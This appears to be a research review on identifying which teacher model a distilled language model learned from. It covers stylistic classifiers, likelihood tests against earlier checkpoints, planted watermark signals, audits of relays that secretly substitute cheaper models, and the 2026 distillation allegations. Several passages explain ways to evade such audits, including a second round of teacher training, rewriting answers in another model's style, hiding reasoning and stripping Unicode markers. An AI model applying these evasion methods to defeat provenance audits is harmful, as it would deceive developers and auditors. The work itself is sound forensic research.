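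Those experiments also tested cases where the real teacher isn't on the list. The researchers trained small modern models on answers from GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3 8B, and kept the ones that distillation had improved, 19 for mathematics and 19 for conversation. SCOUT could abstain if its two best candidates were too close or if two sets of prompts pointed to different teachers. It named the right teacher for 18 of the mathematics students and 15 of the conversation students. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the list, it abstained every time. The template classifier, also allowed to abstain, named a wrong teacher for 11 of the 19 mathematics students.

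Many of the inherited habits are easy to see. Students of Qwen3 wrote "First, let me" and "Let me try", students of Llama wrote numbered headings such as "Step 2: Recall the", and students of GPT-OSS left out the subjects of sentences, as in "Compute product". SCOUT keeps formatting marks, so some of its evidence is layout rather than grammar. But even after the researchers removed the markup, all 19 mathematics students wrote more like their teachers than they had before distillation.

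### What can hide the teacher

A second teacher can quickly displace the first. Jang and colleagues trained 18 students separately on 800 answers from each of two new teachers, which gave 36 cases. SCOUT named the new teacher in 29 cases after 80 answers and in all 36 after 200. In a similar experiment, they removed the new teacher from the list of candidates. By the end of the second round of training, SCOUT named the old teacher in 6 of 18 cases, the rate expected from guessing. Failing to find a teacher is therefore poor evidence that a developer never used it. Reinforcement learning is less of a problem. In 13 public series of models, the known teacher's influence remained measurable at every later stage the researchers checked.

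Text-only methods also have difficulty when the candidates include relatives of the teacher. Jang and colleagues audited seven models trained on R1's answers. With the original ten candidates, SCOUT named R1 as the teacher of all seven. When they added the other six models to each model's candidate list, SCOUT named R1 for only one. Every other text-only method they tried did equally badly, but the method of Rawat and colleagues, which uses token probabilities and a reference checkpoint, still named R1 for six. An evaluator who has only text may be able to identify the right group of related models but not which of them was the teacher.

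An evaluator worried about a related judge may only need to identify the teacher's model family. In the case of student S and judge J, J only has to belong to that family. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, address this easier problem with ATLAS, a different form of the likelihood test. They lightly adapted three copies of one language model, one each on text from GPT, Claude and Gemini. For each student text, they measured how much each adapted copy raised the log-likelihood over the original model. They then adjusted the three gains using text from unrelated families, so that a copy that raises the likelihood of all text gets no advantage.

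ATLAS was tested on six public models with known teachers, two for each teacher family. It attributed between 63% and 94% of each model's texts to the right family. The two GPT students had different base models, Qwen and Llama, so the method evidently wasn't just recognising the base.

ATLAS's results for models without a known teacher are harder to interpret. It attributed 94% of texts by MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo and 85% of those by Kimi K2.6 to Claude, but it could only choose between three families. In Desai and colleagues' experiment, which provided no such list, Claude Fable 5.2 usually identified K2.6's texts as Moonshot's, and the detectors mostly attributed MiniMax's texts to GPT. Ko and colleagues also checked how often none of the three adapted versions beat the unadapted model. This happened for 68% and 75% of texts by two models with no reported distillation from the three families,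 compared with at most 30% for the known students. The check helps to rule out unrelated models, but a model could also pass it because its ordinary training data contained a lot of Claude's writing.

### Asking the student who it is

Models sometimes misidentify themselves when asked. Kimi K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, sometimes identifies itself as DeepSeek. People often take this as a sign of careless distillation. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* (Zhong, 2026) tests how a student model comes to give such answers.

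Zhong collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several teachers, removed any example that mentioned a model or an AI company, and fine-tuned students on the rest. For comparison, other copies of the students were trained on human answers to the same questions. When asked about its identity, the base model OLMo-3-32B called itself Claude in 2.8% of replies after training on human answers and in 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's. It called itself GPT in 45.5% of replies after training on human answers and in 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's. Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on how it identified itself.

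According to Zhong, the student had already been trained on a great deal of AI-written text from the web, and had learned from it which names go with which styles. Style does seem to be the main cause. When another model rewrote Sonnet 4's answers in crude "caveman" English, the effect almost vanished in two of the three students tested. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, a little under half of the effect remained.

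A model fine-tuned only on human answers can still identify itself as GPT 45.5% of the time, so such answers are weak evidence that GPT was its teacher. Their absence is also weak evidence against a GPT teacher, since developers can train a model to give the right name.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers separated the writer from the style by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer questions in one another's style. They either named the model to imitate or showed three anonymous examples of its answers. They then trained Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS students on the results, for 36 combinations in all. As measured by a text classifier, the teachers' answers moved towards the imitated model by an average of 14 percentage points, and the students' answers by an average of 11.

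Training students on a teacher's imitations of another model raised their claims to be that model by only 0.3 points compared with training on the same teacher's ordinary answers, well within the margin of error. Claims to be the actual writer stayed about 18 points higher than after training on human answers. Part of that gap may arise because training on human answers suppresses the name a student already uses, which for GPT-OSS is GPT. DeepSeek was a partial exception, as its claims shifted noticeably towards Claude after training on Gemini's imitations of Claude. Most combinations had only one training run.

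An instruction to imitate another model can therefore shift a student's fingerprint towards a model that never taught it. In these experiments the effect was too weak to hide the teacher, and the classifier still gave the actual writer the largest share in 35 of the 36 combinations. A developer trying to deceive could rewrite the answers more thoroughly, and Jang and colleagues leave tests against deliberate evasion to future work.

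## Naming a teacher when token probabilities are available

An evaluator who can read a student's token probabilities has better evidence than one who has only its answers. Rawat and colleagues' method measures how much more probable each candidate teacher's writing is under the student than under an earlier version of the student. It could usually identify R1 as the teacher, even when the candidates included related models.

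### Measuring the change since an earlier checkpoint

The evaluator sends the same questions to every candidate teacher and collects the answers. Two models then score each answer: the student, and a reference checkpoint that ideally dates from before the suspected distillation. For candidate $k$ and question $i$, the score is

$$f_i^{(k)} = \ell_R\left(x_i, y_i^{(k)}\right) - \ell_S\left(x_i, y_i^{(k)}\right)$$

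Here $x_i$ is the question, $y_i^{(k)}$ is the candidate's answer, and $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the losses under the reference checkpoint and the student. The loss is the average log-likelihood per token with the sign reversed, so the answer that scored −0.88 in the earlier example has a loss of 0.88. More probable text has a lower loss. The method names the candidate with the highest average score as the teacher.

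Suppose there are two candidates, with these average losses:

| | Loss under the checkpoint | Loss under the student | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| Teacher B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Raw likelihood identifies B as the teacher because the student assigns B's text a higher probability than A's. But the checkpoint already did so before distillation, perhaps because B writes in a plain style that most models predict easily. Distillation raised the likelihood of A's text twice as much as that of B's, so the reference-based score identifies A. Some gain for B's text is normal, since training on one model's mathematics answers tends to make other models' mathematics answers more probable.

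SCOUT corrects for bland candidates by comparing the candidates with one another. This score instead compares the student with an earlier version of the student. Habits that came with the inherited weights affect both losses and largely cancel out, so the score also helps with TokenPrint's problem, where a student's fingerprint reflected its inherited weights more than its teacher.

Rawat and colleagues write that the method needs "only black-box access", which usually means sending prompts and reading replies, but the method they describe requires more. The evaluator needs only text from the candidate teachers, so these can include proprietary models like Claude and o1. But the evaluator also has to feed that text into the student and the checkpoint and read off the probability of every token. Anyone with the right hardware can do this if both models' weights are public, but many commercial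 APIs don't allow it. The method therefore suits an open-weight student, whether or not the teacher is proprietary. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) assumes much the same access for image models, with the student's weights and the teacher's API available.

### Tests with known teachers

Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small models (two Qwen, one Llama and one Gemma) on about 1,000 answers from each of three teachers: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Doing this with two sets of mathematics and reasoning problems gave 24 students, and they kept the 19 that distillation had improved. They also included Gemma 3 27B as a candidate teacher, although it had taught none of the students. They tested each student on the problem set it had not been trained on.

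The score identified the right teacher for all 19 students. Raw likelihood did so for two, fewer than the four or five expected from guessing. A variant that adjusts for how compressible the text is got seven right, but those were exactly the seven students of Llama, the same result as picking Llama every time. The researchers report accuracy under whichever of two decision rules did better, which could make a weak method look better than it is. That hardly matters here, because when they sorted each candidate's scores and compared the candidates rank by rank, the true teacher came first at least 99.9% of the time. Identification was also perfect when they tested the students with programming questions.

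The signal appears very early in training. The team saved copies of one student every 16 training examples, and after 32 examples they could already identify the right teacher from the score, whichever of the three it was. This took only one effective update, because training begins with a learning rate close to zero and the student hadn't changed at all after the first 16 examples.

These conditions were favourable because the student differed from the checkpoint only by distillation. An outsider may have only an approximate checkpoint. For students built on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the researchers tried Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a larger model from the previous release, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they tried the base versions of both models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, the method still identified the students of Llama 3.3 but never those of GPT-OSS. A likely reason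 is that the comparison then includes Meta's own instruction training, which would also make Llama-like answers more probable.

Jang and colleagues found that an already distilled checkpoint can also be the wrong reference. They tested twelve descendants of R1's students on mathematics prompts. The method identified R1 as the teacher for all twelve when the reference was the original Qwen base, but for only three when it was the distilled student. R1 had influenced both the student and its descendants, so subtracting one model's loss from the other's removed that influence. An evaluator who uses the most recent earlier version as the reference may therefore erase the evidence of the teacher.

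The method also did well on public models whose training Rawat and colleagues hadn't controlled. They tested DeepSeek's six R1 students and s1.1-32B, which another group had trained on R1's answers, against ten candidate teachers, including Claude Opus 4.6, o1 and o3. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all seven models on both sets of problems. Because the models share a teacher, this is closer to one success repeated than to seven separate ones. The result for s1.1-32B on one of the problem sets was also partly a test of memory, because the model's training data, according to Jang and colleagues, contain every question in that set, each paired with an answer from R1.

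### Deciding whether distillation happened at all

The method described so far always names one of the candidates, even if the student learned from none of them. To decide whether there was any distillation, Rawat and colleagues look at the margin between the best and second-best average scores, which should be large if the real teacher is among the candidates and smaller if it isn't.

The margin has to exceed a threshold, which they set using models whose teachers they know. They choose the value that gives the highest F1 on those models. Then they check that the margin isn't above the threshold by luck. For each question they take the difference between the two leading candidates' scores, and they test whether the average difference is significantly greater than the threshold, using

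$$t = \frac{\delta - \tau}{s_d/\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\delta$ is the margin, $\tau$ the threshold, $s_d$ the standard deviation of the differences and $N$ the number of questions. If the differences don't follow a bell curve, they use a test based on ranks.

In the example above, the margin between A and B is 0.15. With a threshold of 0.067, 200 questions and a standard deviation of 0.20, $t$ is 0.083 divided by 0.0141, or about 5.9, so the margin passes the test easily. A margin of 0.08 would give a $t$ of only 0.9 and would not pass. Testing that 0.08 margin against zero instead of the threshold would give a $t$ of 5.7. With 200 questions, almost any margin is significantly above zero, even for models that never learned from any candidate.

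To further guard against false alarms, the researchers multiply the p-value by the number of rival candidates, because they picked the leading candidate for having the highest score. They also require a significant result for the same teacher on both problem sets.

To test how well thresholds carry over, they ran each of the 19 students on both problem sets, once with its teacher on the list and once with its teacher removed. That makes 76 decisions about whether the margin clears the threshold, and always answering "distilled" would get 38 right. They got 63 right when they set the threshold without any students built on the base model under test, and 46 when they set it without any students of the teacher under test.

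The next table gives the results of the full test. A false detection means the test named another model after the researchers removed the real teacher.

| Teacher | Students detected | False detections, unseen student | False detections, unseen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
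| All | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

The size of the margin depends much more on the teacher than on the student. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 write out long reasoning, and their students have large margins. Llama's students have small ones, which rarely clear a threshold suited to the other two. A lower threshold leads to the opposite error, naming a model that was not the teacher. A student of GPT-OSS has probably also moved closer to Qwen3, the other reasoning model, than to Llama or Gemma. If GPT-OSS is not among the candidates, that difference can be large enough for the test to name Qwen3. Three teachers are too few to confirm this explanation, as Rawat and colleagues acknowledge.

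A fixed threshold can also be much less accurate on public models than on controlled ones. A threshold of 0.067 gave 85.5% correct decisions on the controlled students, but only 53.6%, or 15 of 28, on the seven public students of R1. When the team instead tested each of the seven with a threshold set on the other six, 26 of 28 decisions were correct, and the full test detected six of the seven models with no false detections. It missed s1.1-32B, whose margin of 0.105 on problems it hadn't trained on fell short of a threshold of 0.176. That higher threshold suggests that 0.067 did badly because it was too low for these models and would have let through many false alarms.

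An evaluator looking for an undisclosed teacher usually has no known students of that teacher to calibrate on, which makes the task harder. Jang and colleagues repeated the controlled test with students they trained themselves. For unseen teachers, they got 43 of 76 decisions right on mathematics, with 10 false detections among 19 students. On conversation they got 38 right, no better than always answering "distilled", with 12 false detections. With error rates like these, an accusation against a named developer would be hard to defend.

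Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a short conference paper, avoid borrowing a threshold by calibrating for one teacher at a time. They train 50 stand-ins for the suspect on the teacher's reasoning and another 50, independent of the teacher, on the answers that came with the dataset. For each of 500 questions, they measure the probability each stand-in assigns to the teacher's reasoning and fit one bell curve to each group. To score the suspect on a question, they divide how well its probability fits the first curve by how well it fits the second, then take the logarithm. They add up these scores across all the questions, and the p-value reflects how many of the 50 independent stand-ins have a total at least as high as the suspect's.

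With Qwen2.5 7B as the teacher and Llama 3.2 3B as the student, a single question barely separated the two groups (an AUC of 0.67), but the totals separated them completely. The test still flagged students that had learned from paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning, though their totals were lower. With 50 independent stand-ins, the p-value can't go below 1/51, or about 0.02, so a stronger claim would require training more stand-ins.

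This approach requires a lot of inside knowledge. Chen and Du assume that the questions come from the suspect's own training data, which a teacher's owner might recover from API logs, and that the suspect and the stand-ins had the same training procedure. An outsider without logs might try to recover the questions from the student. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a way to do this, which relies on distilled models choosing their tokens with near certainty when they answer questions they have trained on. A more basic limitation is that the independent stand-ins never learned from any model's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the test can distinguish this teacher's students from another's.

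### When identification fails

The method fails most seriously when the teacher's reasoning is hidden. R1 publishes its full reasoning, which makes up most of its output. On one problem set, its responses averaged 5,086 words, with only 284 in the final answer. When Rawat and colleagues used only the final answers, the method named R1 for none of its seven students. Guessing among ten candidates would be right 10% of the time, so the remaining evidence was consistently misleading as well as weaker. Many proprietary reasoning models show users only a summary of their reasoning, or none. If student S learned from such a teacher T, the method could miss T and instead name an open model that publishes its reasoning.

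Unusual instructions can also disguise a teacher. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer in a special format that changes its usual style, then trained four students on its answers. The method identified Llama as the teacher of two of them. When the researchers first showed each candidate a few of the student's own answers, so that it would write the test answers in a similar format, the method identified Llama for three. Four students are too few for a dependable error rate, but the remedy takes little extra work, and an evaluator can try it without knowing the original instructions.

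The choice of test questions can matter just as much. When Jang and colleagues used two sets of conversational prompts, the method named R1 for none of its twelve descendants on one set and four on the other, even with the right checkpoint. It also did badly on the two original R1 students, so the descendants' later training doesn't explain the failure. Conversational prompts aren't always a problem, though. The method detected 13 of 19 students trained on conversational answers, compared with 11 trained on mathematics.

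All these tests assume a single teacher in the last stage of training. A second teacher can mask the first, as it does for text-only methods. Jang and colleagues retrained 18 students on a new teacher's answers, and the reference-based score then pointed to the new teacher in 14 cases, although the checkpoint was older than both rounds of training. Rawat and colleagues also leave open what happens when one model writes the training data and another rewrites it.

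### Unusual characters in o1 and o3

A separate clue for two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, is that they use characters outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 letters, digits and punctuation marks, unusually often. To test whether students learn this pattern, Rawat and colleagues saved each of o1's answers in two forms, one with the original Unicode characters and one with every non-ASCII character replaced by a code, so that a bullet point became \u2022. They then measured how much the loss on each form fell from the checkpoint to the student.

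If the loss fell by 0.30 for the original text and by 0.24 for the coded version, the gap is 0.06. A positive gap means the student now predicts the characters themselves better, in addition to anything else it learned from o1. Four students trained on o1's summaries and answers had gaps between 0.057 and 0.073. For nine Llama and Gemma models that had probably never learned from o1, the gaps ranged from −0.073 to 0.037, and most were within 0.01 of zero.

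Three of those nine had statistically significant gaps, so significance is a poor criterion. The researchers go by the size of the gap instead. They used only 100 questions from one problem set and treat the result as a cue to combine with other evidence. A developer could also remove the signal by converting the characters before training.

### Tentative findings on QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

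Rawat and colleagues applied both methods to well-known models whose teachers are undisclosed or disputed. They call the results a "preliminary exploration rather than evidence sufficient to support definitive conclusions", partly because these models may have had several teachers and the candidate teachers may have learned from one another. One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the project. This is relevant to results that concern a competitor.

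The clearest result is for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. With the earlier QwQ-32B-Preview as the checkpoint, R1 came first on both problem sets by a wide margin. Alibaba may therefore have trained QwQ-32B on R1's output, and the dates fit, since R1 came out in January 2025, between the preview in November 2024 and QwQ-32B in March 2025. But R1 was also the wordiest candidate, with nearly twice as many words per answer as the next. Any training that taught QwQ-32B to reason at greater length could have moved it towards R1's style, even without R1's text.

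For DeepSeek-R1, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. The Unicode gap was 0.937, about 13 times the largest gap among the students known to have learned from o1, which makes it harder to interpret. The checkpoint was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and more distant relative than the ones in the controlled tests, and other differences between it and R1 may account for part of the gap. R1 could also have learned from OpenAI models indirectly, through the OpenAI-written answers on web pages in its base training data.

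In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek of running organised campaigns to distil American models for R1 and V3, and Alibaba of doing the same for Qwen. If they are right, o1 is a plausible source for R1, but the stylistic result remains weak evidence for that link.

The GPT-OSS results mainly show what happens without a good checkpoint. Rawat and colleagues fell back on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from years earlier, and R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest. o1 ranked low, but its score is lowered because its reasoning is hidden, and a trace of it in GPT-OSS would be unsurprising because OpenAI made both. Both GPT-OSS models had large Unicode gaps, and the 120-billion-parameter model's gap fell from 0.83 to 0.32 when the researchers used the smaller GPT-OSS model as the checkpoint. They consider any conclusion about these two models highly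 uncertain.

### Tracing single sentences of reasoning

Token probabilities can also show which parts of a student's answer resemble its teacher. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave distilled students questions in competition mathematics and graduate-level science, then split the answers into sentences. They ran each answer through the distilled student, the same student before distillation, and the teacher to get each model's token probabilities. The method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, so it won't work for most proprietary teachers.

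For each sentence they take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is $e$ raised to the average log-likelihood per token. "It is Paris", with −0.88 per token in the earlier example, gets 0.42. They then sort the sentences by comparing the three values:

- In a shared sentence, all three values are within 0.1 of one another.
- A teacher sentence is much more probable under the teacher than under the original student.
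- A student sentence is much more probable under the original student than under the teacher.
- In a boosted sentence, the teacher and the original student roughly agree, but the distilled student gives a different value, usually a higher one.

Suppose the distilled student assigns a sentence a probability of 0.80. If the teacher assigns it 0.70 and the original student 0.35, it counts as a teacher sentence. If the teacher assigns it 0.40 and the original student 0.42, it counts as boosted, because the student could already have written it and distillation made it more likely. The cut-off for "much more probable" varies between 0.1 and 0.2 across models and tests, because Liu and colleagues choose the value that best separates the categories.

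Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the students' reasoning on average. Teacher sentences were especially common near the beginning, where the students analysed the question and planned their approach. One student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, switched almost entirely to teacher sentences after about 4,000 tokens. The Qwen model it was built from could handle only about that much text, so the student had few patterns of its own to use past that point. An evaluator who examines only the final answer would miss most of this evidence, which is consistent with what happened when Rawat and colleagues hid R1's reasoning.

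The categories help somewhat in naming a teacher. For a student of R1, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-OSS-120B in R1's place. Teacher sentences became the rarest kind, and student sentences became relatively common. However, they tested only one wrong candidate, and GPT-OSS writes its reasoning in an unusually clipped style. A "teacher sentence" is one to which the supposed teacher assigns a higher probability than the original student does, so a model that reasons much like R1 might pass the same test.

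In the two students that DeepSeek trained, teacher sentences were also more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues therefore chose, from several teacher answers to each training question, the one with the most teacher sentences. Across four combinations of teacher and student, this raised average accuracy on mathematics tests by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random. The sentences that carry the teacher's fingerprint can therefore also be the ones that improve the student. If judge J favours sentences in S's answers that resemble T's, some of that preference may be deserved.

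## Deciding how much a stylistic match proves

A stylistic match shows that a student model's text resembles one candidate teacher's more than the others'. Evaluators usually want to know whether the student trained on that candidate's output. The resemblance may have another cause, though, and even a careful test sometimes gives a false positive.

### Other explanations for a match

Several things besides distillation can make student S write like model T, and an evaluator can check for most of them.

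- **Shared training data.** In the TokenPrint experiments, models trained on identical data were about as alike as fine-tuned models and their bases. An evaluator can test an earlier checkpoint of S. If it already resembled T before the suspected distillation, the cause is probably older. Another useful comparison is a third model that trained on the same data and had no contact with T.
- **Model-written web text.** S may have picked up T's habits from web pages. Other models trained on web crawls from the same period should then show them too, so S's contemporaries from unrelated developers make a good control group. Dates can also rule T out, since S can't have learned from a model released after its own training ended.
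- **A common teacher.** If a third model taught both S and T, they may resemble each other as siblings do and, as Jang and colleagues found, text alone may not distinguish a teacher from its other students. An evaluator should therefore include plausible common teachers among the candidates, and check whether S has moved closer to one of them than to T.
- **The prompt.** Services often add hidden instructions to a user's request. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a system prompt of the kind a reseller might use made every substitute model claim to be the model it replaced. Evaluators can vary their own instructions and, where the weights are public, run S without anyone else's.
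- **Forwarding.** The text may really be T's. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot silently passed customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as Kimi's. Running a local copy of S removes this possibility.

### Imitating the conversation so far

Models also pick up the style of the conversation they are in. Tian studied this in the case of relays, companies that resell access to expensive models. A dishonest relay could answer the first four of eight turns with the model the customer paid for, then switch to a cheaper one. Later turns cost the most because each request resends the whole conversation, so the switch saves 52% to 61% of the bill.

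Tian trained a classifier on replies from 11 models and set it to reject about 5% of the paid-for model's genuine replies. When the paid-for model was Claude Sonnet 5.5 but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had written the whole conversation, the classifier flagged the fifth reply as not Sonnet's in 97% of cases. That fell to 72% when DeepSeek took over from Sonnet after four turns. When the substitute was Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet's cheaper relative, detection fell from 87% to 54%. When the paid-for model was GPT-6.1 Sol, detection of DeepSeek fell only from 98% to 92%.

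Training the classifier on conversations that had passed from one model to another raised detection of DeepSeek from 72% to 83%. But detection of MiniMax M3, which was not in the training data, stayed at 55%.

To find the cause, Tian altered the earlier turns while keeping the fifth request the same. Paraphrasing those turns removed much of the resemblance to Sonnet or Sol. When the paraphrase imitated a third model, the substitute's reply became more like that model's writing instead. The substitutes were evidently imitating style, and DeepSeek copied almost nothing word for word. The effect was still strong six turns after the switch.

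A long conversation can also change a model's answers to one-word questions like Bruckner's. Asked for a random digit, Gemma 3 27B mostly answered 3 in fresh conversations and 7 in long ones. A test using random-number questions, with a threshold based on fresh conversations, rejected the genuine Gemma in every long conversation and the genuine Sonnet in 28% of them.

Tian's remedy, LINEUP, compares replies to the same history. At each turn, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the official model several times. The classifier then scores how much each official reply, and the relay's reply, looks like that model's work. If the relay is honest, its reply is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking. Leaving aside ties, the ranking gives a p-value:

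$$u = \frac{r+V}{m+1}$$

Here $m$ is the number of official replies, $r$ is how many of them look less like the official model than the relay's reply does, and $V$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With four official replies, a relay's reply that ranks last gets a $u$ between 0 and 0.2. That proves little, because an honest reply ranks last one time in five. Tian therefore adds up $-2\log u$ over several turns. For an honest relay, the total over four turns exceeds 15.5 5% of the time. If a relay's replies rank last in all four turns, with $u$ values of 0.10, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.12, the total is 17.7 and the auditor rejects the relay.

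With Sonnet and Sol as the paid-for models, LINEUP wrongly rejected 5.6% of 160 honest sessions and caught 81% of 240 sessions with a substitute. Auditing four turns took 16 official replies, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. The official replies have to be recent. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days late, and the test rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. Most of the benefit comes from the matched comparison, not the ranking. An ordinary threshold set on honest conversations of the same kind and date caught 77%, though auditors rarely have such conversations.

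LINEUP checks whether a particular model wrote a reply, so it can't identify a teacher. But evaluators looking for a teacher can make the mistake it corrects. If T wrote the earlier turns of a transcript, or the example answers in a prompt, S may sound like T without having trained on T's output. Evaluators should use fresh, single-turn answers, or give S and every model they compare it with the same history.

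### How far a match should change the estimate

If the test still points to a teacher after an evaluator has dealt with these explanations, the chance that the result is right depends on the test's error rates and on how plausible distillation was beforehand. Rawat and colleagues' full test detected 13 of 19 students and, with unfamiliar teachers, made 5 false detections in 19.

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 learned from a candidate teacher. At those rates, the test flags about 68 of the 100 and about 237 of the other 900. Only 68 of the 305 flagged models, or 22%, are true cases. The same calculation works with odds:

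$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{13/19}{5/19} = \text{odds before} \times 2.6$$

A prior probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, which a match raises to 2.6 to 9, or 22%. A prior of 50% means even odds, which a match raises to 2.6 to 1, or 72%. The prior has to come from evidence outside the test, such as whether the developer had access to the teacher and whether the release dates fit.

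A negative result doesn't settle the matter either. The test missed 6 of 19 students and named nobody in 14 of the 19 cases where that was the correct answer. A negative result therefore multiplies the odds by 6/14, or 0.43, which lowers a prior of 50% only to 30%.

These rates are very uncertain. With samples of 19, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 87% for detection and from 9% to 51% for false detection. If both rates were at the unfavourable ends of their intervals, a match would not support a shared lineage. If both were at the favourable ends, it would raise a 10% prior to about 52%. The intervals also assume that the 19 students are independent, but they share three teachers. Every student learned from some teacher, so the false-detection rate could be different for models that learned from none.

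Jang and colleagues' replication on mathematics had a false-detection rate of 10 in 19. At that rate, a match could raise a 10% prior only to about 17%, even if the test caught every true case.

A second test helps most if it can fail for different reasons than the first. Two classifiers applied to the same answers may both respond to the same hidden prompt or web text, in which case multiplying their likelihood ratios overstates the evidence.

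### Logs, weights and planted signals

Some evidence of lineage doesn't depend on natural writing habits. Matching weights reveal inheritance but not distillation. A provider can tell from its access logs who requested a model's answers and how many, but not whether anyone trained on them. Outsiders usually can't inspect those logs.

A teacher's developer can also plant a signal in advance. Xu, Robey and colleagues, in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, build on a common watermark. At each position, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is "green". An ordinary version of the watermark makes every green token slightly more likely. Xu and colleagues instead favour the green tokens that a student is most likely to learn to produce, which they estimate with a small stand-in model, the proxy. The change to the score of token $v$ is proportional to

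$$\Delta_v = P(v)\,(g_v - P_G)$$

where $P(v)$ is the proxy's probability for the token, $g_v$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and $P_G$ is the proxy's total probability for green tokens. If $P_G$ is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.30 gets +0.15, but one with a probability of 0.01 gets only +0.005. A non-green token with a probability of 0.20 gets −0.10.

After training, the owner checks whether the suspect model produces green tokens more than about half the time. A model that never learned from the marked text should not favour them, so the owner can calculate a false-alarm rate instead of estimating it from a few known students. Xu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, conversation and code with small Qwen and Llama students. They found their signal easier to detect than the ordinary watermark for the same loss of quality in the teacher's text.

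*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports that rewriting the teacher's reasoning can also plant a signal, which can be detected with essentially no false alarms. The signature in *How To Catch a Distilled Model*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, was less reliable. It was clear when a student learned from the teacher's probabilities. When the student learned from text alone, the p-values were 0.012 and 0.035, depending on the correction, and neither met the post's threshold. The experiments used only one pair of models.

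Planted signals can't reveal training on answers that a developer collected before the teacher's owner started planting them. Text containing these signals can also reach a student through web pages or another student, so detecting them shows that the student learned from the teacher's text, but not that its developer set out to copy the teacher.

### The distillation allegations of 2026

The best-known accusations of distillation rest mainly on access records. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

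Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same activity. The metadata for Moonshot matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic describes these records but doesn't reproduce them. The "behavioral fingerprinting" it mentions means recognising suspicious patterns in API traffic, not Claude's style in another model's writing.

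Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. A model trained this way could learn what Claude approves of without training on Claude's text or learning to write like Claude. That connection would matter to evaluators, but a style test could miss it.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies list which American models the companies allegedly copied and which skills they wanted, and describe traffic routed through resellers and grey-market proxies. They say that Moonshot used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. These details concern access and training, not resemblances between texts.

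The agencies list models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. That is a reason not to treat each entry as established, though it doesn't refute the wider accusation.

China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation is common practice, including in the United States, according to the Associated Press (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI didn't immediately respond to the AP's request for comment.

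A Moonshot employee had answered an earlier White House accusation about K3 in July. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that the employee pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot had trained a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good argument against Fable 5 having supplied most of K3's abilities. It is a weaker argument against a late round of fine-tuning on Fable 5's outputs, since a few dozen examples were enough to leave a detectable trace in Rawat and colleagues' small student model. It also doesn't rule out training on outputs from earlier Claude models.

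Several AI experts objected to the July accusation too, calling it "political" or "reckless". They pointed to the lack of public evidence and argued that a model's output isn't copyrighted. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter that month urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised data collection.

Desai and colleagues found several of Claude's habits in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and fewer in their predecessors. This stylistic evidence is independent of the access records for Moonshot and supports them, though the alleged forwarding makes text collected through Moonshot's own service harder to interpret. The public evidence is stronger for the claim that companies collected Claude's answers on a large scale than for any claim about how much those answers influenced a particular model.

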